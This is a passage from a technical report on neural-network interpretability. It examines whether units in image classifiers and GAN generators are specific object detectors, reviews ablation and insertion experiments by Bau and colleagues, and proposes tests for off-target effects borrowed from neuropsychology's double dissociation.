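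The paper reports the same figure for the unit with the highest informedness in the network (0.91), which also prefers Monarchs. No unit had a figure below 96%. These percentages are the share of images above the threshold that belong to other classes, which depends heavily on how rare the class is. The paper calls them false-alarm rates, but they do not fit the definition given above.

Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other images can be above the threshold, but 9% of 720,295 is about 65,000 images, compared with at most 1,241 monarchs. Other images can therefore make up at most about 98% of those above the threshold, so the published figure of over 99% seems slightly too high. If monarchs made up half of the sample, at most about 8% of the images above the same unit's threshold would be other images.

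The rarity of the class therefore makes the unit look like a worse butterfly detector than it would in a balanced sample, but this doesn't show that the unit is specific. Even if only 96% of the images above the threshold were false alarms, they would include about 27,000 photographs of other things. Judging what the unit responds to requires knowing whether these are mostly moths and other butterflies or a mixture of everything orange, which can't be determined from a single rate.

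Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximisation, which uses an image generator to produce pictures that activate a unit as strongly as possible. Volunteers looked at panels of 100 such pictures and said whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. In the output layer, where training assigns each unit to a class, at least 80% of the volunteers answered yes for 59% of the units. They did so for only 4% of the units in conv5 and 3% in fc6.

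When the volunteers agreed on an object for a conv5 unit, that object matched the class of the most activating photograph about a third of the time and never matched the class with the highest CCMAS. For unit 183, the volunteers saw dogs, the most activating photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, and the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor". So the methods can differ on both which class a unit is most selective for and how selective it is.

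### The bus units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16

AlexNet is an old network, and the AlexNet units had not been selected for their overlap with objects, so Gale and colleagues took three units from two later classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Each had the highest IoU with buses in its network according to Network Dissection.

| Unit with the best overlap for buses | Precision | CCMAS | Mean for buses | Mean for other images |
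|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 0.00 | 0.52 | 72.5 | 22.8 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 0.27 | 0.55 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 0.53 | 0.82 | 157.6 | 15.2 |

All three units are much more active for buses on average, but none reaches the 75% criterion. The first has no bus among its top 60 images. By the definitions used here, they are selective for buses, but there is no good case for calling them specific.

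The comparison is somewhat unfair to dissection because Gale and colleagues tested the units against one label per photograph. A street scene labeled as another class may contain a bus, and a bus unit's correct response to it would be counted as a false alarm. They also chose buses partly because the class was easy to plot, and three units are a small sample. The results for these two networks are suggestive, while the case against AlexNet's units is based on thousands of units.

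### Can a partial detector still be useful?

One can defend calling these units detectors on the grounds that a detector need not be exclusive, just as a smoke alarm that sometimes reacts to toast is still a smoke alarm. Gale and colleagues accept that the dispute is partly about terminology, and suggest a moderate standard under which a unit counts as a detector if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms.

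Unit 1199 does not meet this standard at either of the two thresholds they describe. The high threshold gives 59 hits and one false alarm but 1,182 misses, and the low threshold gives far more false alarms than hits. The invented tree unit does meet the standard at a threshold of 3, with 600 hits, 400 misses and 500 false alarms, all on hedges. A unit can therefore meet the standard while responding to two classes, although the standard is sensible for a detector.

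Good evidence supports the weaker claim that such units carry useful information about a class. AlexNet's best butterfly unit has an informedness of 0.91, so a Monarch is at least ten times as likely as another image to activate it above the threshold. A later layer can combine several such units into a reliable decision, as AlexNet evidently does for the photographs it classifies correctly. Removing selective units from a classifier also tends to harm classification of their preferred classes more than of others.

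Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four measures of face selectivity to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Up to 20% of individual units were selective by an index based on the ratio of responses to faces and other things, but at most 3% were selective by any of the other three measures. For whole channels, which correspond to this report's "units", a different measure gave the highest count, up to 35%. The measures' rankings of channels also agreed poorly with a ranking by the effect of removing each channel. The strongest correlation was only 0.29 in absolute value.

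Lado and Dobs then took 96 channels chosen by each measure and trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from their activations. The accuracy was very similar for all four sets. This supports the reply about usefulness, because channels can carry information about faces whichever measure picks them out. But usefulness doesn't show whether a channel is specific, because the test measured only how well the channels distinguish faces, and a channel equally informative about cars would have done just as well.

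### Which scores work for a generator

Gale and colleagues describe the GAN units found by Bau and colleagues as impressively selective, and propose testing them with signal detection measures in future work. The scores need some changes first, because a generated scene contains many classes. If every picture of a churchyard contains trees, grass, buildings and sky, a unit's average activation is the same over "pictures with trees" as over "pictures with grass". The class selectivity index is then 0 for every unit, including one that is active only on trees.

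The comparison has to be between regions. The researcher computes the mean activation, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate over labelled pixels instead of pictures. The invented units M and N, which had the same overlap score for trees, come apart immediately:

| Invented example: share of pixels where the unit is active | Unit M | Unit N |
|---|---|---|
| Trees (hit rate) | 40% | 28% |
| Grass | 40% | 0% |
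| Buildings | 2% | 0% |
| Sky | 0% | 0% |
| Everything except trees (false-alarm rate) | 5.9% | 0% |

M is active on exactly the same share of the grass as of the trees. The combined false-alarm rate of 5.9% does not show this, because most non-tree pixels are buildings and sky. The per-class rates are the most useful of these scores for judging specificity, and they do not depend on how much of the picture each class fills.

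For a generator, precision is the share of a unit's active pixels that lie on the target class, which is 48% for M and 100% for N. Unlike the rates for separate classes, precision depends on the area of each class, so a unit in a generator of forests could have a high precision for trees just because the images contain little else. The class selectivity index can also be applied to generators, but it has the same weakness as before. Using the shares in the table as class means, M's index is 0.48 with four classes. If the scenes contained 96 more classes on which M is never active, it would rise to 0.98.

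The localist criterion is too strict to be practical here. A single tree pixel that the segmentation model labels as grass can close the gap, and so can the coarse maps of the middle layers. Leaving out pixels near class borders reduces the effect of the coarse maps. The hit rate at 95% precision, which Gale and colleagues also report, allows a few errors and is a better choice for generators.

For text-to-image models, the prompt can be used as the label instead of a segmentation, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that labels of this kind are incomplete. A picture made from the prompt "a dog" may also contain unlabelled grass, a fence and a ball. The researchers also found that scores that work with such labels favour descriptions that are too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that is active on all pets.

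## Evidence from switching units off and on in GANs

These scores describe where a unit is active, not how it affects the image. To measure that effect, Bau and colleagues altered activations in the middle of a generator and looked at what changed in the pictures. They introduced the method in 2018 and used it again, with some changes, in 2020. Their experiments are good evidence that small sets of units control trees, doors and several other objects, but they address only in passing whether the same units also control anything else.

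### How ablation and insertion work

The method splits the generator as before, with x = f(r) as the step from the layer's activations to the picture. The researcher picks a set of units, U, and a set of positions, P, on the layer's grid, then replaces the activations of U at P and leaves all the others, written r_rest, as they were:

- original picture: x = f(r_U,P, r_rest)
- ablation: x_a = f(0, r_rest)
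- insertion: x_i = f(k, r_rest)

The later layers generate a new picture from the altered activations, and the segmentation model marks the target class in it. The researcher then compares the amount of the class across versions, averaging over many random inputs. All versions of a picture come from the same random input, so the intervention caused any difference between them. Comparing pictures that happen to contain trees with pictures that don't can't isolate the units' effect in this way, because the two groups also differ in many other ways.

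The constant k is a list with one value for each unit. Bau and colleagues set each value to the unit's mean activation at the positions where the target class appears, weighting each position by how much of its patch of the picture the class covers. A patch that is all door counts four times as much as one that is a quarter door. Insertion therefore sets the chosen units to the values they typically have at a door.

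What a test shows about specificity depends on the positions where a unit is switched on or off. Bau and colleagues measured insertions one position at a time, but they measured ablations over the whole grid. A whole-grid ablation switches a tree unit off on the grass and the buildings as well as on the trees, so the grass should change if the unit contributes to it. An ablation restricted to the tree positions would miss most of this effect.

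### The average causal effect

To put a number on the influence of U on a class c, Bau and colleagues use the average causal effect (ACE), a standard measure from the statistics of causation:

δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

Here s_c is 1 where the segmentation model finds the class and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over random inputs and positions. The ACE is the amount of the class with the units forced on minus the amount with them forced off. To compare common classes with rare ones, Bau and colleagues divided these amounts by the average amount of the class in unaltered pictures.

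Adding and subtracting the unaltered amount splits the formula into two parts:

δ(U→c) = (E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x)]) + (E[s_c(x)] − E[s_c(x_a)])

The first bracket is the gain from insertion, which bears on whether the units are sufficient, and the second is the loss from ablation, which bears on whether they are necessary. The ACE adds the two, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Suppose, as an invented example, that trees cover 12% of the unaltered pictures, 36% after one set of units is inserted everywhere and 6% after that set is ablated. The gain is 24 / 12 = 2 and the loss is 6 / 12 = 0.5, so the ACE is 2.5. Another set might raise tree cover to 42% when inserted and leave it at 12% when ablated. Its ACE is also 2.5, even though the generator produces just as many trees without those units.

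The loss can never exceed 1, because an ablation can remove at most all of the trees. The gain can be much larger for a rare class. If doors cover 1% of the pictures, it could in principle reach 99. It therefore helps that Bau and colleagues report their ablations separately, as the share of the target's pixels that disappear, although they also call this figure the average causal effect.

The formula works for any class c, not only the one researchers chose U for. For example, the effect of a set of tree units on grass is δ(U→grass), which they can compute from the same altered pictures. A high δ(U→tree) shows that the set influences trees, but to judge whether it is specific to trees, researchers also need the value for every other class on the list.

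### Searching for a set of units

Since an object tends to depend on several units, Bau and colleagues needed a way to find good sets. Trying them all is impossible, since there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. They replaced the yes-or-no choice with a weight α_u between 0 and 1 for each unit, which says how far to push that unit towards full ablation or full insertion:

- partial ablation: the activation r_u becomes (1 − α_u) r_u
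- partial insertion: the activation r_u becomes α_u k_u + (1 − α_u) r_u

If a unit has an activation of 10, a class constant of 20 and a weight of 0.3, partial ablation lowers its activation to 7 and partial insertion raises it to 13. A weight of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a weight of 1 applies the full intervention.

Because the weights vary continuously, the search can improve them in small steps. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates from a random sample of pictures and positions how each weight should change, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats. The quantity to minimise is

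−δ(α→c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large effect on the target class. The second, scaled by λ, penalises large weights because Bau and colleagues wanted as small a set of units as possible. After every step, the search moves any weight outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.

According to the supplement to *GAN Dissection*, each weight in the search starts at the unit's IoU with the class divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so the best-matching unit's weight starts at 1. After the search, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 highest weights and set the rest to zero. They use 20 for every class and generator so that the results are comparable.

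Half of the sampled positions already contain the class, and the other half do not but would if all 512 units were set to k. For a rare class, sampling at random would waste most of the effort, since a random position in a church scene is usually a poor place for a door. The even split also gives ablation and insertion similar influence on the result. The search therefore excludes places, such as most of the sky, where setting every unit to k would not produce a door. The final measurements include such places, because they use the whole picture for ablations and uniformly sampled positions for insertions.

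The search minimises a quantity that has no term for any class except the target. In the invented churchyard, switching off either unit P or unit Q halves the trees, so the two units do equally well on the ablation part of the score, although switching off Q also removes a third of the grass. If switching off Q removed slightly more of the trees than switching off P, the search would rank Q above P despite the lost grass.

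### Choosing units by effect or by overlap

A simpler method is to choose the 20 units whose active areas best match the class, measured by intersection over union (IoU), which requires dissection but no interventions. In 2018, Bau and colleagues compared the two rankings by ablating successively larger sets of tree units chosen each way. In 2020, Bau and colleagues dropped the search and used IoU alone.

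The two criteria can select different units, because a unit's activity can differ from its effect. A unit that matches trees well ranks high by IoU even if it has no effect on them, but the search's penalty should reduce its weight. A unit that affects trees but matches them poorly can enter the set only through the search. A set chosen by effect is more direct evidence of which units control trees.

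Choosing units by their effect has no such advantage for a claim about specificity. IoU penalises activity outside the trees, because that activity enlarges the union of the two areas. The penalty is weak, since the invented units M and N reached the same score with very different activity on grass. The search starts from the IoU values but adds no penalty of its own, so from then on a unit loses no weight, however active it is on other objects or however much it alters them.

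### What the ablations removed

The best-measured ablation targeted trees in a generator of outdoor church scenes. In 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of layer4 by their IoU with trees and switched off more and more of them. Trees became fewer and smaller. With the top 20 units off, the generator produced 53.3% fewer tree pixels across 10,000 random images.

This is a large effect for about 4% of the units in one layer, but nearly half of the tree pixels remain. These must come from activations outside the set, so the 20 units chosen by IoU fall short of the 2018 aim, which was to find a set where the units outside it hardly matter to the object.

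Bau and colleagues used the search to find a set of 20 units for each of five classes in a generator of conference rooms. The classes were people, curtains, windows, tables and chairs. They ablated each set in 1,000 pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared, while tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished.

How easily an object could be removed also depended on the scene. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 window units in each of five generators, trained on different kinds of scenes, and found that windows were easiest to remove from conference rooms. In bedrooms, windows were as persistent as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. They suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows.

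This is plausible, but the fixed size of the sets could also explain the result. If conference-room tables depend on about as many units as the 31 that match tables in the dining-room generator, switching off 20 leaves many working. Enlarging the set until the tables vanished, or until the whole room became unrecognizable, would help distinguish the two explanations. Both may be right, since a generator might use more units for an object it has to draw in every picture.

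How easily an object can be removed does not show whether the units involved are specific to it. Switching off one set of units might erase every person from a conference room but also the chairs they were sitting on, while switching off another set might only shrink the tables but leave everything else unchanged.

The paper reports one change in another class in the window experiment. In some scenes, similar-looking objects, such as paintings, replaced the windows. The segmentation model counts these windows as removed, so the ablation looks successful, but the generator still produced a framed rectangle on the wall. Perhaps units outside the ablated set, shared by windows and paintings, supply the frame. The paper gives no figure for the increase in paintings, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

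### Removing artifacts

Bau and colleagues also applied ablation to artifacts, visible flaws that make some generated pictures look unrealistic. For each of the 512 units in layer4, they looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 that activated it most. They picked 20 units whose pictures had noticeable artifacts, which took about ten minutes.

They then generated 10,000 pictures in which these units were highly active and compared them with 50,000 real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. Ablating the 20 artifact units cut the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 randomly chosen units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. Online workers judged the pictures with the artifact units ablated to be more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9%, about chance, for the random units.

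*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of a talk on the same work, gives different figures for this experiment. The FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and the preference is 79.0%. The FID falls by a similar proportion in both sets of figures (39% here and 37% in the other), so the conclusion does not depend on which set is correct.

The control with random units rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would improve the pictures. It doesn't test specificity, because it compares the effects of different units on one outcome rather than the effects of the same units on different outcomes. The sample is also biased towards the artifact units, since Bau and colleagues selected pictures in which those units were highly active.

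The FID is still the closest these experiments come to measuring damage outside the flawed part of a picture, because it depends on the whole picture. If the ablation had removed the artifacts but badly distorted everything else, the FID would probably have risen. But it can't reveal a modest loss of some object if a larger improvement outweighs it. It also doesn't cover pictures in which the artifact units are only weakly active, where there is less to repair and the ablation might do more harm than good. Bau and colleagues write that the pixels without artifacts stay the same, but they support this with example pictures.

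### Inserting doors

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues found 20 door units in layer4 of the church generator and, at a single position, set them to their mean values for doors. New doors appeared on buildings, with a size, orientation, material and style that suited each building. Where there was already a door, the intervention could make it larger.

In 2020 Bau and colleagues switched on a set of 20 door units at each position in layer4's 8 by 8 grid, one position at a time, in 10,000 pictures. They used the segmentation model to count the new door pixels after each of the 640,000 insertions. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, but nearly impossible to add to trees or the sky.

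The 2018 version of the experiment took its units from the search and set them to the mean activation at doors. The 2020 version took them from the IoU ranking and set each unit to the level it exceeds only 1% of the time. Both versions showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be a product of one particular set of units or activation level.

The door units are therefore sufficient to produce a door only where the other activations represent something like a wall. Even on walls, identical activations of the 20 units led to different doors on different buildings. The units seem to determine whether a door appears, while the surrounding activations determine what it looks like.

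Bau and colleagues followed the effect of the insertion through the later layers to see where the door is lost. They measured the change in each channel relative to that channel's average magnitude. The same small intervention in layer4 led to larger changes in later layers, with a peak at layer12. By layer14, the effect was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers process the door signal differently depending on its location, but Bau and colleagues left open how these layers suppress it in the sky.

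The failures in the sky show that the units add doors only where doors belong, so their effect on doors depends on the context. The failures don't show that the units are specific to doors, because the count of new door pixels leaves out any other changes. An insertion that adds a door to a wall might also add steps or an arch or change the brickwork, and one that produces no door in a tree might still alter the tree.

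### Two uses of "specific"

The word "specific" is used throughout this work with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the caption to the conference-room experiment, Bau and colleagues describe the 20 units as "specific to the object class and independent of the image". The caption to the tree ablation says more explicitly that the choice of units is specific to the tree class. This means that one set of units is used for trees and another for doors, and the tree set is the same for every image.

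Here "specific" describes how the researchers assigned the units. It doesn't mean that the units have no effect on other objects. Twenty random units assigned to trees and used in every picture would also be "specific" to trees in this sense. The word has the same meaning in the 2020 study's phrase "most tree-specific units."

The other meaning concerns effects. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) writes that the causal impacts of neurons (units) are "highly specific". In his example, a church scene, switching off 20 tree units removes most of the trees but does not reduce the buildings. This is a claim about specificity as defined here, so it needs evidence about classes other than trees.

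Bau presents the experiment as a version of a thought experiment by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a surgeon removes from a man's brain all the neurons that represent his mother. The man can no longer describe her, but he can still talk about the red dress she wore. The missing mother corresponds to the missing trees, which Bau and colleagues measured in 10,000 pictures, and the dress corresponds to the buildings, for which the thesis gives one example.

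### What happened to the other classes

The published papers support the claim about buildings in much the same way, with a handful of example pictures. Bau and colleagues note in a caption that buildings remain as the trees disappear. In a 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues write that other objects, such as buildings, are unchanged and that the pictures look about as realistic as before.

The examples are some evidence of specificity. If switching off the tree units regularly wrecked the buildings, pictures like these would be hard to find, and the GANPaint application, in which users paint and erase objects by switching such sets of units on and off, would not work very well. But an average loss of 10% of the grass could go unnoticed in a few pictures, particularly when the amount of grass varies so much from scene to scene. Buildings are also a weak test, because trees are more likely to share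 units with hedges, grass or potted plants than with stone walls.

Even the buildings can't be literally "unchanged". The ablation exposes walls and windows where trees used to be, so the buildings must cover more pixels than before. This makes off-target effects harder to count.

The supplement to *GAN Dissection* contains no figures for other classes after an ablation either. It covers the artifact units, the comparison with human labels, unrealistic pictures that confuse the segmentation model, the search for causal units, the path of the door signal, changes during training and the units of every layer. The main text of the 2020 paper refers to its supplement for several results about classifiers, but for the generator it refers only to videos of image editing there. According to its contents list, Bau's thesis has an appendix on GANs with seven sections, on the same topics as the 2018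 supplement.

The missing figures would have required no new pictures, because the segmentation model can label hundreds of classes. Bau and colleagues could have measured the grass, sky and buildings in the same 10,000 church scenes before and after the ablation. The conference-room experiment has five sets of units and five classes, so there are 25 possible effects, but they report only the five in which the set and the class match. The other 20 would show, for instance, whether ablating the table units also shrinks the chairs. Li and Subramani made this kind of comparison for circuits in language models, and it changed the conclusion considerably.

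Bau and colleagues were aware of the issue in related work. In the half of the 2020 paper about a classifier, they removed the units most important to one kind of scene, then checked the accuracy over all scenes as well. In a later chapter of his thesis, about editing a generator's weights, Bau sets the goal of changing one rule without changing unrelated behaviour. The code and the trained generators are public, so anyone could apply the same standard to the generators' units.

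*GAN Dissection* does not report how many units the sets for tables and chairs share, but even a list of the units in each set would be informative. Two random sets of 20 from a layer of 512 share 0.8 units on average, so if the table and chair sets share seven or eight, those units probably influence both objects. A small overlap would not show that the sets are specific, however, because each set includes only the top 20 units. A unit that ranks fifth for tables and twenty-fifth for chairs would appear only in the table set, even though it may influence both objects.

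### From 20 units to one

On the project page for *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues say that in layer4 of the church generator, unit 365 draws trees, unit 43 domes, unit 14 grass and unit 276 towers. However, the interventions on that page all involve sets of neurons, and each button in GANPaint controls 20 of them. The evidence for the individual labels is therefore the match between a unit's active area and an object, which doesn't establish that the unit draws the object.

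A result for the whole set cannot make up the difference, because many divisions of labour within the set would produce the same total. Two possibilities, again with made-up numbers, are:

| Invented example: share of tree pixels removed | One dominant unit | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 units off | 53% | 53% |
| Only the top-ranked unit off | 50% | 2.65% |
| Only the other 19 units off | 3% | 50.35% |

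In the first generator, 19 of the 20 "tree units" are almost irrelevant to trees. They are in the set because their active areas happen to resemble trees, or because the set had to have 20 members. In the second, no single unit matters much. The effects of removing units one at a time also need not add up to the effect of removing them all, because units can compensate for each other, so that removing any one alone does no harm.

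Bau and colleagues ablated successively larger sets of units for trees. If the trees shrink a little with each added unit, the effect can't all come from the first one. But each step shows only what a unit adds once all the higher-ranked units are off. A unit that seems to have no effect in seventh place might have removed many trees if it had been ablated first, and another might have an effect only because the six before it are off.

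The weights from the search are no more reliable as measures of individual units' effects. The search adjusts all 512 weights together, so the best weight for one unit depends on the weights of the others. A unit that matches the class well also starts with a high weight. If its effect is slight, only the penalty lowers that weight, so the unit may still be among the top 20 at the end, depending on λ and how long the search runs.

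In their artifact experiments, Bau and colleagues picked 20 artifact units by eye. They also scored each unit automatically by FID, using the 10,000 pictures out of 200,000 that activated it most, and selected the 20 units with the worst scores. The two sets shared only ten units, but ablating either set repaired the pictures. Belonging to a set that works therefore does not show that a unit is needed.

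To learn what one unit does, a researcher has to switch off that unit alone, then switch off the rest of the set while leaving that unit on, and record the change in every class each time. A set of 20 units takes 40 ablations instead of one. Each uses the same procedure and segmentation model as the experiments on whole sets.

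## How to test the effect on other classes

Switching off 20 tree units and counting the tree pixels fills in one cell of a larger table. The rows of this table are units or sets of units, and the columns are classes. Each entry is the relative change in a class c after a researcher ablates a set U:

R(U, c) = (N_c(x_a) − N_c(x)) / N_c(x)

N_c is the number of pixels that the segmentation model assigns to class c over the whole sample, x is the set of original pictures, and x_a is the same pictures with the units turned off. An entry of −60% means that the ablation removed 60% of the class's pixels. The conference-room results from 2018 give only the diagonal of such a table, and judging specificity requires the other cells.

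### Three sets and four classes

Suppose a researcher has found three sets of 20 "tree units" in a hypothetical generator of churchyard images. A sample of its images has 100,000 pixels: 12,000 of trees, 11,000 of grass, 40,000 of buildings and 37,000 of sky.

| Invented example: change after ablation | Trees | Grass | Buildings | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | −60% | +5% | +12% | +5% |
| Set B | −60% | −25% | +12% | +5% |
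| Set C | −60% | −55% | −50% | −45% |

The tree column is the same for all three sets. Set A removes trees and shrinks no other class, so it looks specific among these four classes. Set B also removes a quarter of the grass, so it is a shared set. Set C roughly halves every class. Its pictures are no longer coherent, and the segmentation model assigns many of their pixels to classes outside the table. Set C is not a set of tree units, because trees shrink only slightly more than the other classes.

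Dividing the largest off-target loss by the target's loss summarises each row in one number, which is 0 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.92 for C. Averaging the off-target losses instead would hide the loss of grass among many unaffected classes, a problem the class selectivity index shares.

### Classes compete for pixels

The plus signs in the table appear because every pixel has one object label, so when a tree disappears, some other class has to take over its pixels. Set A removes 7,200 tree pixels, of which 4,800 become buildings, 1,850 sky and 550 grass. The church generator likewise drew walls and windows where trees had been. The 12% rise in buildings therefore doesn't mean that the tree units were suppressing buildings.

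The gain can also hide damage to buildings that were already visible. If a fourth set, D, removed the same trees but also destroyed 4,000 of the 40,000 originally visible building pixels, buildings would gain 4,800 pixels and lose 4,000. The table would show a harmless-looking +2%, even though a tenth of the originally visible building pixels were gone.

The remedy is to split the change in two. Let T be the positions where the original picture shows the target class, here trees. For any other class c,

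N_c(x_a) − N_c(x) = N_c(x_a, inside T) + [N_c(x_a, outside T) − N_c(x, outside T)]

Nothing is subtracted in the first term because every position in T was a tree, so the original had no pixels of c there. That term counts what appeared where the trees used to be. The bracket counts what happened to scenery that was already in view, and the corrected effect uses only the bracket:

R*(U, c) = [N_c(x_a, outside T) − N_c(x, outside T)] / N_c(x)

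For set A, the corrected entries for grass, buildings and sky are all 0. Set B's loss of grass grows from 25% to 30%, because the 550 pixels of newly exposed grass no longer offset it. Set D's change in buildings goes from +2% to −10%. Set C's entries stay the same if nothing recognisable appeared where its trees were.

The first term can't be negative, so the uncorrected figure is never lower than the corrected one. Raw pixel counts therefore tend to understate off-target losses and make sets of units look more specific than they are.

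The formula assumes one label per pixel. A segmentation model that also labels materials and colours can mark the same pixel as "tree" and "green", so removing the tree also removes some green. The correction therefore works only among object classes. For insertions, the correction is reversed. A new door covers some wall, so the researcher leaves out the positions where the altered picture shows the target.

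### What the correction still misses

When Bau and colleagues removed windows, paintings replaced some of them. This change happened inside T, so the corrected figure would exclude it. Researchers should therefore report what appears inside T separately. Even then, they can't tell from that list whether a wall was already represented behind the tree or whether later layers generated it to fill the gap.

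Off-target effects are harder to interpret when objects tend to occur together. Suppose the churchyard's benches nearly always stand under trees. When ablation removes the trees, the later layers may stop drawing the benches too, much as they do not draw a door in the sky. The loss of the benches counts as an off-target effect because they were outside T, but the ablated units may have influenced them only through the trees.

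One check is to remove the trees by ablating a different set of units. If the benches vanish whichever set is ablated, they probably depend on the trees. Another check is to repeat the ablation on pictures without trees, where it can't uncover anything behind a tree or remove benches and grass by removing a tree. If benches or grass still disappear, that is strong evidence that the units are shared between classes. If they remain, that is only weak evidence that the units are specific to trees, because tree units may be almost inactive in a picture without trees.

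An ablation that removes a tree can also disturb whatever is next to it, because the grid of layer4 is so coarse. Leaving a margin around each tree out of the measurement avoids this problem, but it also discards the grass at the foot of the tree, where a shared unit is most likely to act. It makes sense to report the results with and without the margin.

Finally, pixel counts don't measure changes in appearance that leave the label the same. If an ablation turns a green lawn brown, the grass column shows no change. Measuring the average colour change over the pixels that keep their label would detect this.

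### Random sets and new pictures

In its control with random units, *GAN Dissection* measured only the realism of the pictures. A table of effects needs a full row for each random set, showing the change in every class. Ablating, say, 200 random sets of 20 units from the same layer shows how much each class usually changes when any 20 units are removed. If random sets typically reduce the grass by 3%, B's reduction of 30% stands out, but a reduction of 4% would not.

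The random units should be about as active as the tested ones. Setting a unit to zero does little if it was already near zero, so almost any set would seem to have a large effect when compared with mostly inactive units.

The pictures used to choose the units should not be the ones used to measure their effect. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the classifier's units by their effect on the training images, then used held-out images to measure the effect of removing whole sets of units. With a generator, this takes almost no extra work, because new random inputs produce new pictures. Using separate pictures matters most when someone searches for a set that removes trees and spares grass, because among thousands of candidates, a few will seem to spare the grass in one sample by luck.

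### Errors in the segmentation

Labelling mistakes can make an off-target effect appear where there is none. Suppose the segmentation model labels 1,000 of the 12,000 tree pixels as grass, so that it counts 12,000 pixels of grass instead of 11,000. A perfectly specific set of units that removes 60% of the trees also removes 600 of the mislabelled pixels, so grass appears to fall by 5%. The correction doesn't help, because these pixels are labelled as grass and so lie outside T.

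Researchers can estimate the size of this error by hand-labeling a few hundred of the pictures, both before and after the ablation. Segmentation models do worse on unrealistic pictures, so the error rate may rise when the units are turned off, and a row like C's may be partly due to segmentation errors.

### Testing hundreds of classes

With 335 object classes, there are 334 off-target effects to test. At the usual 5% level, a set of units with no off-target effects would still show about 17 significant results by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.015%. If the test compares the set with random sets of units, reaching that threshold takes nearly 6,700 random sets.

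A method that takes less computation is to scale the loss in each off-target class by how much it normally varies, find the largest scaled loss for each random set, and check whether the tested set's largest scaled loss exceeds 95% of these. A few hundred random sets are enough.

Both methods guard against wrongly calling a set shared. For a claim of specificity, the mistake that matters is wrongly calling a set specific. A stricter threshold makes that mistake more likely, because real losses of grass can then fail to reach significance. A result of "no significant change" may only mean that the sample was too small to detect one.

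Someone who wants to show that a set of units is specific should choose a tolerance beforehand, for example 5%, and require the confidence interval for the effect on every other class to lie within it. This needs no correction for the number of classes, because every class must pass. Rare classes will often have intervals too wide to pass, and the test is inconclusive for those classes.

### Zero or the mean

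Bau and colleagues ablate units by setting them to zero, which is a natural way to turn off a unit that is inactive over most of the picture. But another unit's activation might range from 4 to 9 in every picture, with the later layers trained on values in that range. Setting that unit to zero gives those layers an input they never normally receive, and the damage may go far beyond the unit's normal effects. Set C could be an example of this.

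Mean ablation replaces the activation with the unit's average over many pictures. This removes the information about where the trees are but keeps the unit's average activation the same. The mean isn't always a normal value for the unit either. If a unit's activation is 20 on trees and 0 elsewhere, and trees cover 12% of the pictures, its mean is 2.4, a value it never takes. Zero is the better choice for that unit. Other options are the mean over positions without trees, or the unit's activations from a different picture.

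No replacement value is right for every unit, so it's best to test more than one. If A's row of results stays the same under all of them, the claim about A doesn't depend on the method. If C's damage to buildings and sky disappears under mean ablation, the zeros probably caused it.

### Why a double dissociation is stronger

Even a clean row like A's could arise because trees are easier to damage than grass. The 20 units might contribute to both, with grass able to withstand their loss.

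Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study patients with brain injuries. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces the standard answer to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed damage to the temporal lobes that impairs visual discrimination. If the same damage spares discrimination by touch, the temporal lobes might be specialised for vision, or visual discrimination might just be easier to disrupt. Such differences in vulnerability can be large. In an experiment by Karl Lashley, rats lost the habit of running a complex maze after lesions of more than 15% of the cortex, but kept the habit of running a simpler one after lesions of up to 50%.

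Teuber therefore asked for a second lesion, at another site, with the reverse result. For the generator, this would be a set of units, G, whose ablation removes grass and spares trees. If trees were merely more fragile than grass, G should not exist.

The patients HM and KF are a famous example of the argument's force. After surgery, HM could still repeat a string of digits but could not store new events in long-term memory. That fitted the theory of the 1960s, in which everything reached long-term memory through short-term memory. Psychologists then found the opposite problem in KF, who had a very poor memory for digits but learned new material normally. The theory could not explain KF, and psychologists moved towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

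The two lesions have to cross over in a particular way. Suppose, in another invented example, that two ablations leave these shares of the original pixels:

| Invented example: share left | Trees | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Mild lesion | 70% | 95% |
| Severe lesion | 40% | 10% |

The mild lesion hurts trees more than grass and the severe one hurts grass more than trees, but the severe lesion is worse for both classes. A single pool of shared units would produce this apparent double dissociation if trees declined steadily with damage while grass declined little at first and then sharply. The psychologist Tim Shallice calls this a resource artefact. To exclude it, a study has to compare the two lesions within each class and show that one leaves more of the trees and the other more of the grass. Using lesions of equal size does not exclude it, because sets of 20 units can differ greatly in how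 much damage they do.

A double dissociation covers only the two classes it compares. Davies notes that Teuber had no data on the discrimination of sounds, so his evidence could separate vision from touch but could not show that the temporal lobes served vision alone. Similarly, comparing A and G would not show whether A also draws hedges. Finding that out requires the results for the other classes in the row.

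### The objection from network models

Teuber wrote that "conclusive proof" of specificity required a double dissociation. Researchers have since produced double dissociations by damaging artificial networks that have no separate parts for the two tasks.

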